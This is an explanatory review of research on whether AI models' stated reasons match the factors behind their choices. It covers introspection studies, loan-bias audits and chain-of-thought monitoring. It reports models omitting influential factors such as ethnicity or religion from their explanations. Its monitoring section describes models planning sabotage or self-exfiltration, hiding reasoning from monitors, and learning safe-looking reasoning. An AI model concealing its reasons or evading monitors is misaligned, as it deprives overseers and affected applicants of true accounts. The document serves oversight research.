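When a model replies "A. Efficacy.", it may leave out safety because the prompt allows only one reason, or because it can't detect that safety influenced its choice. Asking for a weight on every attribute helps separate these possibilities. If the reported weights match the ones researchers infer from the model's choices, the model could have reported more factors if the format had allowed it. If they don't match, asking for a longer explanation only adds errors.

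Freedman and Toni's results suggest that asking models to score every factor fills in the ones a single reason omits, but doesn't correct mistakes about which factor mattered most. When models scored all four attributes without seeing their own choice, the attribute they scored highest was the main driver about as often as the one they named when asked for a single reason.

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for decades, and some of their tests carry over to models.

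### Reasons that people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

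If a shopper choosing between identical stockings says she picked the finer knit, that reason seems to have played no part in her choice, since the knits are the same. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical conclusion many readers draw from this case, arguing that they misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, the shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed finer to her without knowing why it seemed that way.

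Another experiment is a closer example of reasons that are true but incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which hinted at a later answer. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

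Those reasons could well have been right. About half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the hint, and the others may have needed both the hint and a familiar brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right to say that something other than the hidden influence mattered more.

People also make the opposite mistake of claiming to use information that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it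 had lowered at least one rating.

An average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals, as it did with names in the hiring study. But 86% of readers could have been right that the crib description strengthened the passage for them only if it weakened the passage considerably for the rest. Asking people to weigh every factor makes this kind of error more likely, because it prompts them to assign numbers to factors they never used.

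### Self-knowledge or a good guess

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behavior by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would explain a stranger's. This would account for both kinds of mistake. It would also make people especially likely to miss the effects of order and position, which seem absurd as reasons for liking something. In the hotel audit, the models' explanations likewise almost never mentioned a hotel's place in the list.

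To test the idea, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job application to a crisis centre in which five details varied, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgement.

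The effects that readers reported correlated with the actual effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. The readers' correlations were much lower for ratings of how likeable (−0.31), sympathetic (0.14) and flexible (0.11) the applicant was, and the observers again did about as well. Each correlation is based on only five details, so one unusual value could change it a lot. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their reasons.

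Nisbett and Wilson draw a useful standard from the experiment, even if its results are shaky. They say an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation. Models' explanations exceeded this standard by only a few points when *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared them with explanations from other models.

### Comparing experts' stated and fitted weights

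Choice experiments have a counterpart in psychology called policy capturing. Researchers collect many judgements from one person, fit a weighted sum to them, and compare the fitted weights with the weights the person claims to use. Most of the early participants were stockbrokers assessing shares or clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed these studies and found "serious discrepancies" between the two sets of weights in every study that allowed a comparison.

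Nisbett and Wilson thought the more striking result was that almost all of the studies found at least some agreement, but they didn't credit it to self-knowledge. Clinicians learn in training that a high score on a schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so they could state a weight for it before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson therefore recommended also asking experts for their weights in advance, or for the weights an average colleague would use. Only agreement beyond what these answers achieve would count as self-knowledge.

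The method of asking also matters, and is the subject of *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). A person may recognise a description of her own policy even if she can't write one. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. A doctor who misses her fitted policy may therefore just find such descriptions hard to recognise.

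The fitted weights can also be wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions, one that researchers infer statistically and one they elicit from the judge. If a doctor considers a patient's age only when the blood test is abnormal, a simple weighted sum might give age almost no weight, and she could appear to be wrong when she says she uses it.

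### Giving models preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the problem of educated guesses by training models to have random preferences. They worked in five steps:

1. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth is therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
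2. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, who always picks the option with the larger weighted sum. The training data never state the weights.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices.
4. In separate conversations, they showed the models further pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character.
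5. They correlated the reported weights with the estimated ones across all the characters and attributes.

The models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't work out the weights by looking back at what they had chosen. The training had changed their choices, since the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

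The two models' reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 when the same questions were put to the original versions of the models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve, about 68% of reports would correctly indicate whether a character wants more or less of an attribute, compared with 50% by chance. Even perfectly accurate reports would have a correlation below 1, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights.

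Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report better. They gave each model an example of a correct report for each of 50 characters, half the total, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results.

| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Random | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
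| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Reports of random preferences improved even though the examples contained nothing about the characters in the test. Learning that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings gives a model no information about what Thor wants in a refrigerator. The model must already have had the information about Thor but failed to express it in its earlier reports. The examples may have helped partly by teaching the model that strange preferences are acceptable answers.

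The last two rows come from 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, so the models had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The gains show that the training helps with more than artificial preferences. But the models could again be making educated guesses about these preferences, and comparing them with the original model can't rule that out, because it has much the same ideas about the characters.

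According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found for people is about 0.80, so the trained models come close. However, the models report general weights, and the attribute with the largest weight doesn't always contribute most to a particular choice, as in the worked drug example. A model could therefore report all its weights correctly and still name the wrong attribute when explaining a particular choice.

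### Retrieving a description or monitoring a decision

A model could produce an accurate report in two ways. Training might leave it with something like a belief that Macbeth hates high ceilings, which it retrieves when asked. Or it might monitor its own processing while it weighs the options. Plunkett and colleagues say that training on choices may, as a side effect, have taught their models to report the matching weights, but they don't claim that the models introspect.

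Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations instead of merely using them. To show why privileged access isn't enough, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passes a threshold. The message could be reliable, and an internal state would cause it, but nothing in the system would be monitoring that state as such.

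They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. They tested other evidence for introspection and found that it can easily mislead, but they didn't rerun Plunkett and colleagues' experiment.

In one earlier study, models had to predict how firmly they would hold to a fact when a prompt contradicted it, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" could match or beat the models, so a model can do well at this task without access to its own internal states.

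Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which a researcher altered a model's internal state to push it towards a concept, then asked whether it detected the change. They added trials in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards the concept instead. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in those trials too, so the models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting the tampering itself.

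A stored description of a model's usual weights can help people who rely on the model's explanations, but it will mislead them when a decision departs from those weights. Such departures are possible, since Yamin and colleagues found that adding a probability of illness to a prompt changed how models weighed their possible mistakes. Plunkett and colleagues compared averages over many choices with averages over many reports, so their results don't show whether a report would reflect such a change.

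### Looking inside models trained in the same way

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on open models whose internals they could examine. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports. Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices.

| Correlation | Earlier in training | Later in training |
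|---|---|---|
| Weights used and weights intended | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but training on the choices never made their reports accurate. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports even correlated negatively with the weights the models used, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. Of the Gemma 4 models they tested, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, reported accurately, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices in the same way.

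A model can therefore act consistently on a preference and still report it badly. But it may still have some access to the information it needs to report accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have worked out its preferences by imagining choices, but this was a single run and doesn't show how the reasoning helped.

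To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the newly trained parts of the network layer by layer. A network processes text through its layers in order, and the preferences appeared to be located five or six layers earlier in the more accurate version of Qwen3-32B. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later ones. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words.

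They then tested whether accurate reporting relies on the same components as choosing. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small add-on to the earlier version of Qwen3-32B and another to the later version. Both learned the choices, but only the add-ons to the later version produced accurate reports. An attribution method scored how much each component of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.34 for the add-ons that produced accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

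A direct intervention supports this result. Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Recovering a given share of that behaviour took only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many components in the models that reported accurately.

This is good evidence that the accurate models' choices and reports partly depend on the same stored preferences, but it is much less useful for judging an individual model. If the similarity scores followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time.

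All the accurate reporters also came from the later version, so the additional training could have increased the similarity for some other reason. Comparing characters within the earlier version avoids this problem, but in that comparison the similarity scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

The dispute about introspection remains open partly because the two groups define the word differently. Atkinson and colleagues require a report to be accurate and to arise from the process it describes, and some of their models probably meet that standard. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own processing. Shared machinery doesn't show that a model does this, because a model that merely retrieved a preference for both tasks would also use the same machinery for both.

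### Training models to cite what changed their answers

The models gave all of these reports when asked for weights. An ordinary explanation is harder, because the model has to pick out the influential feature without anyone pointing to it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on both abilities in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They inserted either a random word or an opinion favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half of the insertions in their data changed the model's answer.

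The first experiment used supervised training, which shows a model the correct output for each example. The model had to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. After training, Qwen's predictions on new questions from the same datasets correlated with the truth at 0.55 for inserted random words and 0.59 for opinions. On other datasets, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13.

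Cheah and colleagues report that the models still failed to cite the influential insertions when they explained their answers, and often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. They say supervised training taught the models to detect these insertions but not to disclose them. But their table of explanation scores leaves these models out, so it doesn't show how large the failure was.

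"Detection" may also overstate what the models learned. The yes-or-no question names the insertion, whereas a request for an explanation doesn't, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second without hiding anything. An outside observer could also have learned from the thousands of labelled training examples which kinds of insertion tend to change the model's answers. The models did poorly on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned such patterns rather than a general ability to detect influences.

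In the second experiment, Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own good outputs. The model wrote 16 explanations for each training question. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it cited an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an explanation cites an insertion and whether that insertion changed the answer.

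| Insertion | Model | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

If a model's omissions and false mentions are equally common, a score of 0.66 on this balanced data means 83% of its explanations correctly mention or omit the insertion. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would be correct half the time.

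The training on random words barely carried over to other datasets, while Qwen's training on opinions carried over very well. This may be because the opinions always favour a wrong answer, so a model that gives that answer has probably followed the opinion. The model could score well by citing the opinion whenever its answer agrees with it. Anyone who read the question and the answer could apply the same rule, so a high score on opinions isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge. The explanations would still be more useful to a reader than ones that never mention the opinion.

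Training on one kind of insertion also did little to help models disclose the other. The paper's text and table differ on the most notable result, a score of 0.18 for Llama. According to the text, this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, which would suggest that it had learned a general rule about disclosing influences. In the table, the 0.18 is for training on opinions and testing on random words, and the transfer described in the text scores only 0.06.

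One of the published examples shows that the reward can miss a paraphrase. Qwen had to decide whether a description of a woman posing as a soccer player implied that "a model is smilingly doing a shoot". Adding "smilingly" changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, its explanation already said that the second sentence introduced the idea of smiling, but the automatic check counted the word as missing because "smiling" didn't match "smilingly". A trained version gave nearly the same explanation with the exact word and received the reward. So some of the measured improvement on random words could come from repeating the words exactly.

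In the other example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. After the researchers added the word "tutorially" to one option, a trained model switched to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. It then explained that Remy would give them "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the model's answer, but it earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

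Cheah and colleagues also note that they identified the influential insertions before training, and that the trained models may answer differently. Part of the gain could therefore come from answers shifting to fit the old labels. They also report that the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't cite the insertion, which reduces the risk of a false mention but gives readers less information.

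### How far knowing and disclosing come apart

Changing the prompt can be an easier way to get a model to report the factors behind its answers. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the concept-based correlation from *Walk the Talk?*. On social-bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 when it reasoned before answering and 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards. On medical questions, Llama 3 8B scored higher when it explained afterwards (0.42) than when it reasoned first (0.29).

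McMillan and colleagues also compared models with and without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. On the medical questions, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.22, compared with 0.08 for the untuned version. For the 8B model, the scores were 0.29 and 0.02. The researchers caution that the tuned models may score better partly because they follow the instructions more consistently.

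These differences are all uncertain because each score comes from only 20 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, the 90% intervals overlap (0.32 to 0.91 and 0.12 to 0.71). Even a reliable difference between prompts would be hard to interpret. If the prompt changed only the explanation, the model must already have been able to report the factors it had left out. But reasoning first can also change the decision, in which case the two explanations describe different decisions.

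Asking directly about a suspected factor encourages false claims, though it seems a simpler way to find out what a model knows. In the word-pair experiment, about a third of the students said, when asked, that the memorised words had probably affected them. But for one answer, the number who reported an influence was more than twice the estimated number influenced. Mehta's models also often reported hints that weren't there when told to look for them. A model's "yes" is evidence that it knows a factor affected its answer only if it usually says "no" about factors that had no effect.

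Plunkett and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model having knowledge that it didn't report well, because 50 examples about other characters were enough to bring it out. In contrast, the earlier version of Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, gave poor reports of preferences that already guided most of its choices. An observer who saw only the reports couldn't tell these cases apart. Measuring how much each contributes to the omissions in one-reason explanations would require a single reason, a full set of weights and direct answers about both real and irrelevant factors, all for the same decisions, which none of these experiments collected.

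## What overseers can and cannot learn from stated reasons

A compliance officer at a bank, a regulator and an engineer at an AI company may all read the same explanation from a model to learn different things. A true but partial reason may be enough to predict the model's next loan decision and still be useless for finding out whether the model discriminates.

### Whether the model used a forbidden factor

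A rule against considering ethnicity covers small effects as well as large ones, so an overseer can't check compliance by learning only the main reason for a decision. In one loan application that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, a 55-year-old janitor reported earning $156,564 a year and asked for a loan to buy a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application when the text described him as Caucasian. The stated reason was that his income looked inconsistent with his job and suggested possible fraud. The model approved the loan when the text described him as African American, and its explanation described the same income as strong.

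The doubt about his income is reasonable, and it may well have led to the rejection. The overseer needs to know why it arose in only one version. The difference in this pair could be chance, but across 1,490 applications the model approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often. Its explanations mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

An explanation that leaves out a forbidden factor is therefore weak evidence that the factor had no influence. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't use applicants' religion. Suppose also that a model that uses religion cites it 12.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's rate in the loan cases where changing the religion changed the decision, and that a model that doesn't use it never cites it. After the overseer reads one explanation that doesn't mention religion, the probability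 that the model uses it is:

(0.5 × 0.876) / (0.5 × 0.876 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.467

An explanation that doesn't mention religion lowers the probability that the model used religion only from 50% to 47%. If models that used religion cited it 90% of the time, the same explanation would lower the probability to 9%.

Reading more explanations helps only if the overseer knows how often the model cites a factor that changed its decision. If that rate is 12.4% for religion, a hundred explanations that never mention religion would almost rule out its use. But GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender when it explained its choice of nurse, and at a rate of zero, no number of explanations would reveal gender's influence. To learn the rate, the overseer needs an audit that finds cases in which the factor changed the decision.

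### A worked audit

A bank might want to detect an effect of 3.7 percentage points, the amount by which religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals. It could write two versions of each application that differ only in religion, get one decision on each, and count the pairs in which the decisions differ. Arcuschin and colleagues saw different decisions in 5% to 20% of pairs. If the bank sees them in 10%, a 3.7-point effect means that 6.85% of pairs favour the minority religion and 3.15% favour the majority one.

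The number of pairs needed for McNemar's test is approximately:

n = [z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²)]² / d²

Here p is the share of pairs in which the decisions differ (0.10), and d is the effect (0.037). The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists.

n = (0.620 + 0.264)² / 0.001369 ≈ 571

The bank should expect the decisions to differ in about 57 of the 571 pairs, with 39 favouring the minority religion and 18 the majority one. If it tests 50 factors instead of one, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.1%, which raises z₁ to 3.29 and the number of pairs needed for each factor to about 1,244.

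| Pairs in which the decisions differ | Pairs needed for one factor | Pairs needed per factor when testing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 285 | 621 |
| 10% | 571 | 1,244 |
| 20% | 1,145 | 2,491 |

No single explanation, even an accurate one, could reveal this effect. In 90% of pairs the decision is the same for both religions, and when it differs, the difference may be due to chance. If the explanation for one decision mentioned religion, the bank would know that religion can matter, but not how much it changes approvals across all applicants.

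These figures hold only if the edits change nothing except religion, the applications are independent of one another and resemble real ones, and the bank has guessed the share of differing pairs correctly. The list must also include the right factor, which an automated search can miss. Arcuschin and colleagues ran theirs five times on Gemma 3 12B and found a gender effect in every run but an effect of English proficiency in only four.

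An audit that finds no effect doesn't prove that a factor has none. If the bank found equal numbers of changes in each direction among 571 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 3,840 pairs, and a one-point effect would still mean ten more approvals per thousand applications.

### What a rejected applicant could change

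Credit applicants often want to know what to do differently next time, and one reason can be enough if it is the right one. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these "principal reasons" with explanations that tell an applicant what would have changed the decision.

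Lenders normally give no more than four reasons. They must give the actual reasons, including every principal one, but they don't have to list minor factors or explain how a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that it was too short. The duty to give reasons can apply even to an informal refusal. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a lender that evaluates someone's information and tells them it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy has denied an application.

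The sample form for these notices includes the reason "unable to verify income". A lender could easily summarize Claude's doubts about the janitor's salary with that phrase. If his ethnicity had prompted the doubts, a notice issued under an anti-discrimination law would conceal discrimination. An accurate summary of the model's explanation may therefore not give the actual reasons for the decision.

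Even with a simple scoring system, lenders can defend several choices of "principal" reasons. The rule doesn't define "principal", and its official interpretation suggests two ways to choose. Lenders can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant has 82 points and needs 88.

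| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 28 | 25 |
| Credit history | 45 | 27 | 35 |
| Total | 82 | 90 | 105 |

Her largest shortfall is in length of employment (16 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, and in income (20 points) when she is compared with all applicants. But if paying off a credit card would add 6 points to her credit history, that may be the most useful advice, even though credit history is already her strongest factor. A notice could list both income and employment, but with dozens of factors and room for only four, the two comparisons could produce different lists.

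Barocas and colleagues trace the difference to two purposes. An applicant who wants to contest a loan denial needs to know what counted most against her, even if she can't change it, while one who plans to reapply next year needs to know the easiest change that would get her approved. That advice can mislead her about why she was denied, because it may name something she can control when race or another fixed characteristic largely decided the outcome.

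The advice can also fail because she doesn't know about the other factors. If she is told to raise her income, she might take a better-paid job and be rejected again because she has only just started it. If she waits for a raise in her current job, her income and length of employment both go up, and she may need a smaller increase in income than the lender suggested. If the stated reason is "length of employment", she may not know whether hers is too short or too long, because a model could learn to score people who have spent two to four years in a job above those who have stayed longer.

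Lenders also choose which change to recommend. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, when a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper one. She may never learn that the cheaper loan was possible. Lenders could give her a list of possible changes, but a long enough list would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. They could also tailor the advice to her, but they would need to know about her health, family and plans.

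Lenders retrain their models, so advice that was correct when an applicant received it may not work by the time she has followed it. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal by Wachter and others that lenders commit to approving anyone who makes the recommended change.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision, wording that, like "principal reasons", allows it to omit some factors.

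Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an amendment postponed the compliance deadline for most of these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the duties for high-risk systems but depends on the same category, so it is less clear when people can rely on it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly provided more time. By 2019, a body that interprets the EU's data protection law had concluded that it requires explanations of specific decisions.

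### How the model will act in similar cases

As in the drug example, a partial reason is often enough to predict a model's decisions on similar cases, provided the factors it omits stay roughly the same. Overseers can test this on the kinds of cases they expect. For example, a bank that plans to lend to younger people should check whether the model's explanations help predict its decisions on younger applicants. This usually takes fewer cases than a search for small biases, because the effects are larger. Suppose explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 78%, and reading them changes whether a prediction is right in 20% of cases. By the formula used in the audit, about 243 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

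The result applies only to the version of the model that the bank tested, so the bank has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Good predictions also don't rule out discrimination. The bank could predict nearly every decision from applicants' debts and still miss a small effect of religion.

### Whether an explanation helps people spot wrong answers

Many overseers have to decide whether to accept an answer they can't check themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati simulated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

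Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of supporting material, which was the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

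| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The table supports only part of what Palod and colleagues conclude. They say that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept answers whether or not they were correct, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that defended the answer raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged.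 Measured by the difference in the last column, chains of thought helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did.

Adding arguments for and against was the only change that clearly moved both figures in the right direction, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by some 25 people, so chance could easily explain a 7-point drop in the acceptance of wrong answers. Even so, an overseer who worries more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting right ones has some reason to ask for arguments on both sides.

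More worryingly, participants said the after-the-fact defence had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the defences of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Participants didn't judge answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues point out that most of the answers with unhelpful chains of thought were wrong, so a confusing chain of thought may be a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

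### Whether the model is pursuing something harmful

One incriminating line in a model's reasoning is enough to justify an investigation, so an engineer looking for planned sabotage doesn't need a complete account of that reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on this. An automated system, often another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block an action or look at it more closely.

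*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. Models may tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they may need to. The second reason comes from the transformer design, which nearly all leading models use. For each piece of text the model writes, information passes through a series of layers and can't go from a later layer back to an earlier one. To continue a long calculation, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it again, using the chain of thought as working memory.

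The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require long planning. If so, the model has to write some of that planning down. Models also learn from human text, so by default they use words roughly as people do. In experiments, models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors reading the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

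This argument doesn't apply to the small influences that choice experiments and audits uncover. A model can favour the first hotel on a list or an applicant's name without any long calculation, so it doesn't need to write this down. Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness usually involve simple questions and don't distinguish what models need to write from what they tend to write. How often a model admits to using hints on a multiple-choice test might therefore not show whether it would reveal a complicated plan.

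Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence than reasoning that looks harmful. The model may have done the harmful part internally and written down only the rest. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning, especially once people trust models with important tasks. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety.

Developers can also make stated reasons less reliable as evidence by training on them. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks safe, it may learn to write safe-looking text without changing what it does. Korbak and colleagues see a similar danger in showing chains of thought to the public, because complaints about embarrassing reasoning would push developers to train it away. They don't recommend for or against publishing chains of thought.

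Recent evidence suggests that this kind of monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that later stages of training could increase their ability to control what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reach a similar conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models. They find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

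### What each remedy costs and misses

Overseers can get more than a single reason, but the methods differ greatly in cost and in the access they require.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a ranked list of factors | One longer reply per decision | Factors the model can't or won't report; may add factors that had no effect |
| Audit paired cases | Hundreds or thousands of pairs per factor | Factors nobody thought to test, very small effects, and the cause of any one decision |
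| Test predictions | A few hundred new cases, repeated after each update | Factors that don't vary in the test cases |
| Train the model to disclose influences | Labelled examples and the ability to retrain the model | Influences unlike those in the training examples |

A ranked list of reasons takes the least effort to get and is most useful as a source of hypotheses to test. The experiment with financial advisers showed that an overseer shouldn't treat such a list as complete, and should occasionally check whether the model also claims to have used details that had no effect.

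Audits give the strongest evidence about a named factor, and an auditor only needs to be able to send the model questions. But the workload grows quickly. Testing 50 factors with 1,244 pairs each takes 124,400 decisions, plus the work of writing and checking the edits. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided about a third of model calls by stopping a test early when the answer was already clear or a significant result was very unlikely.

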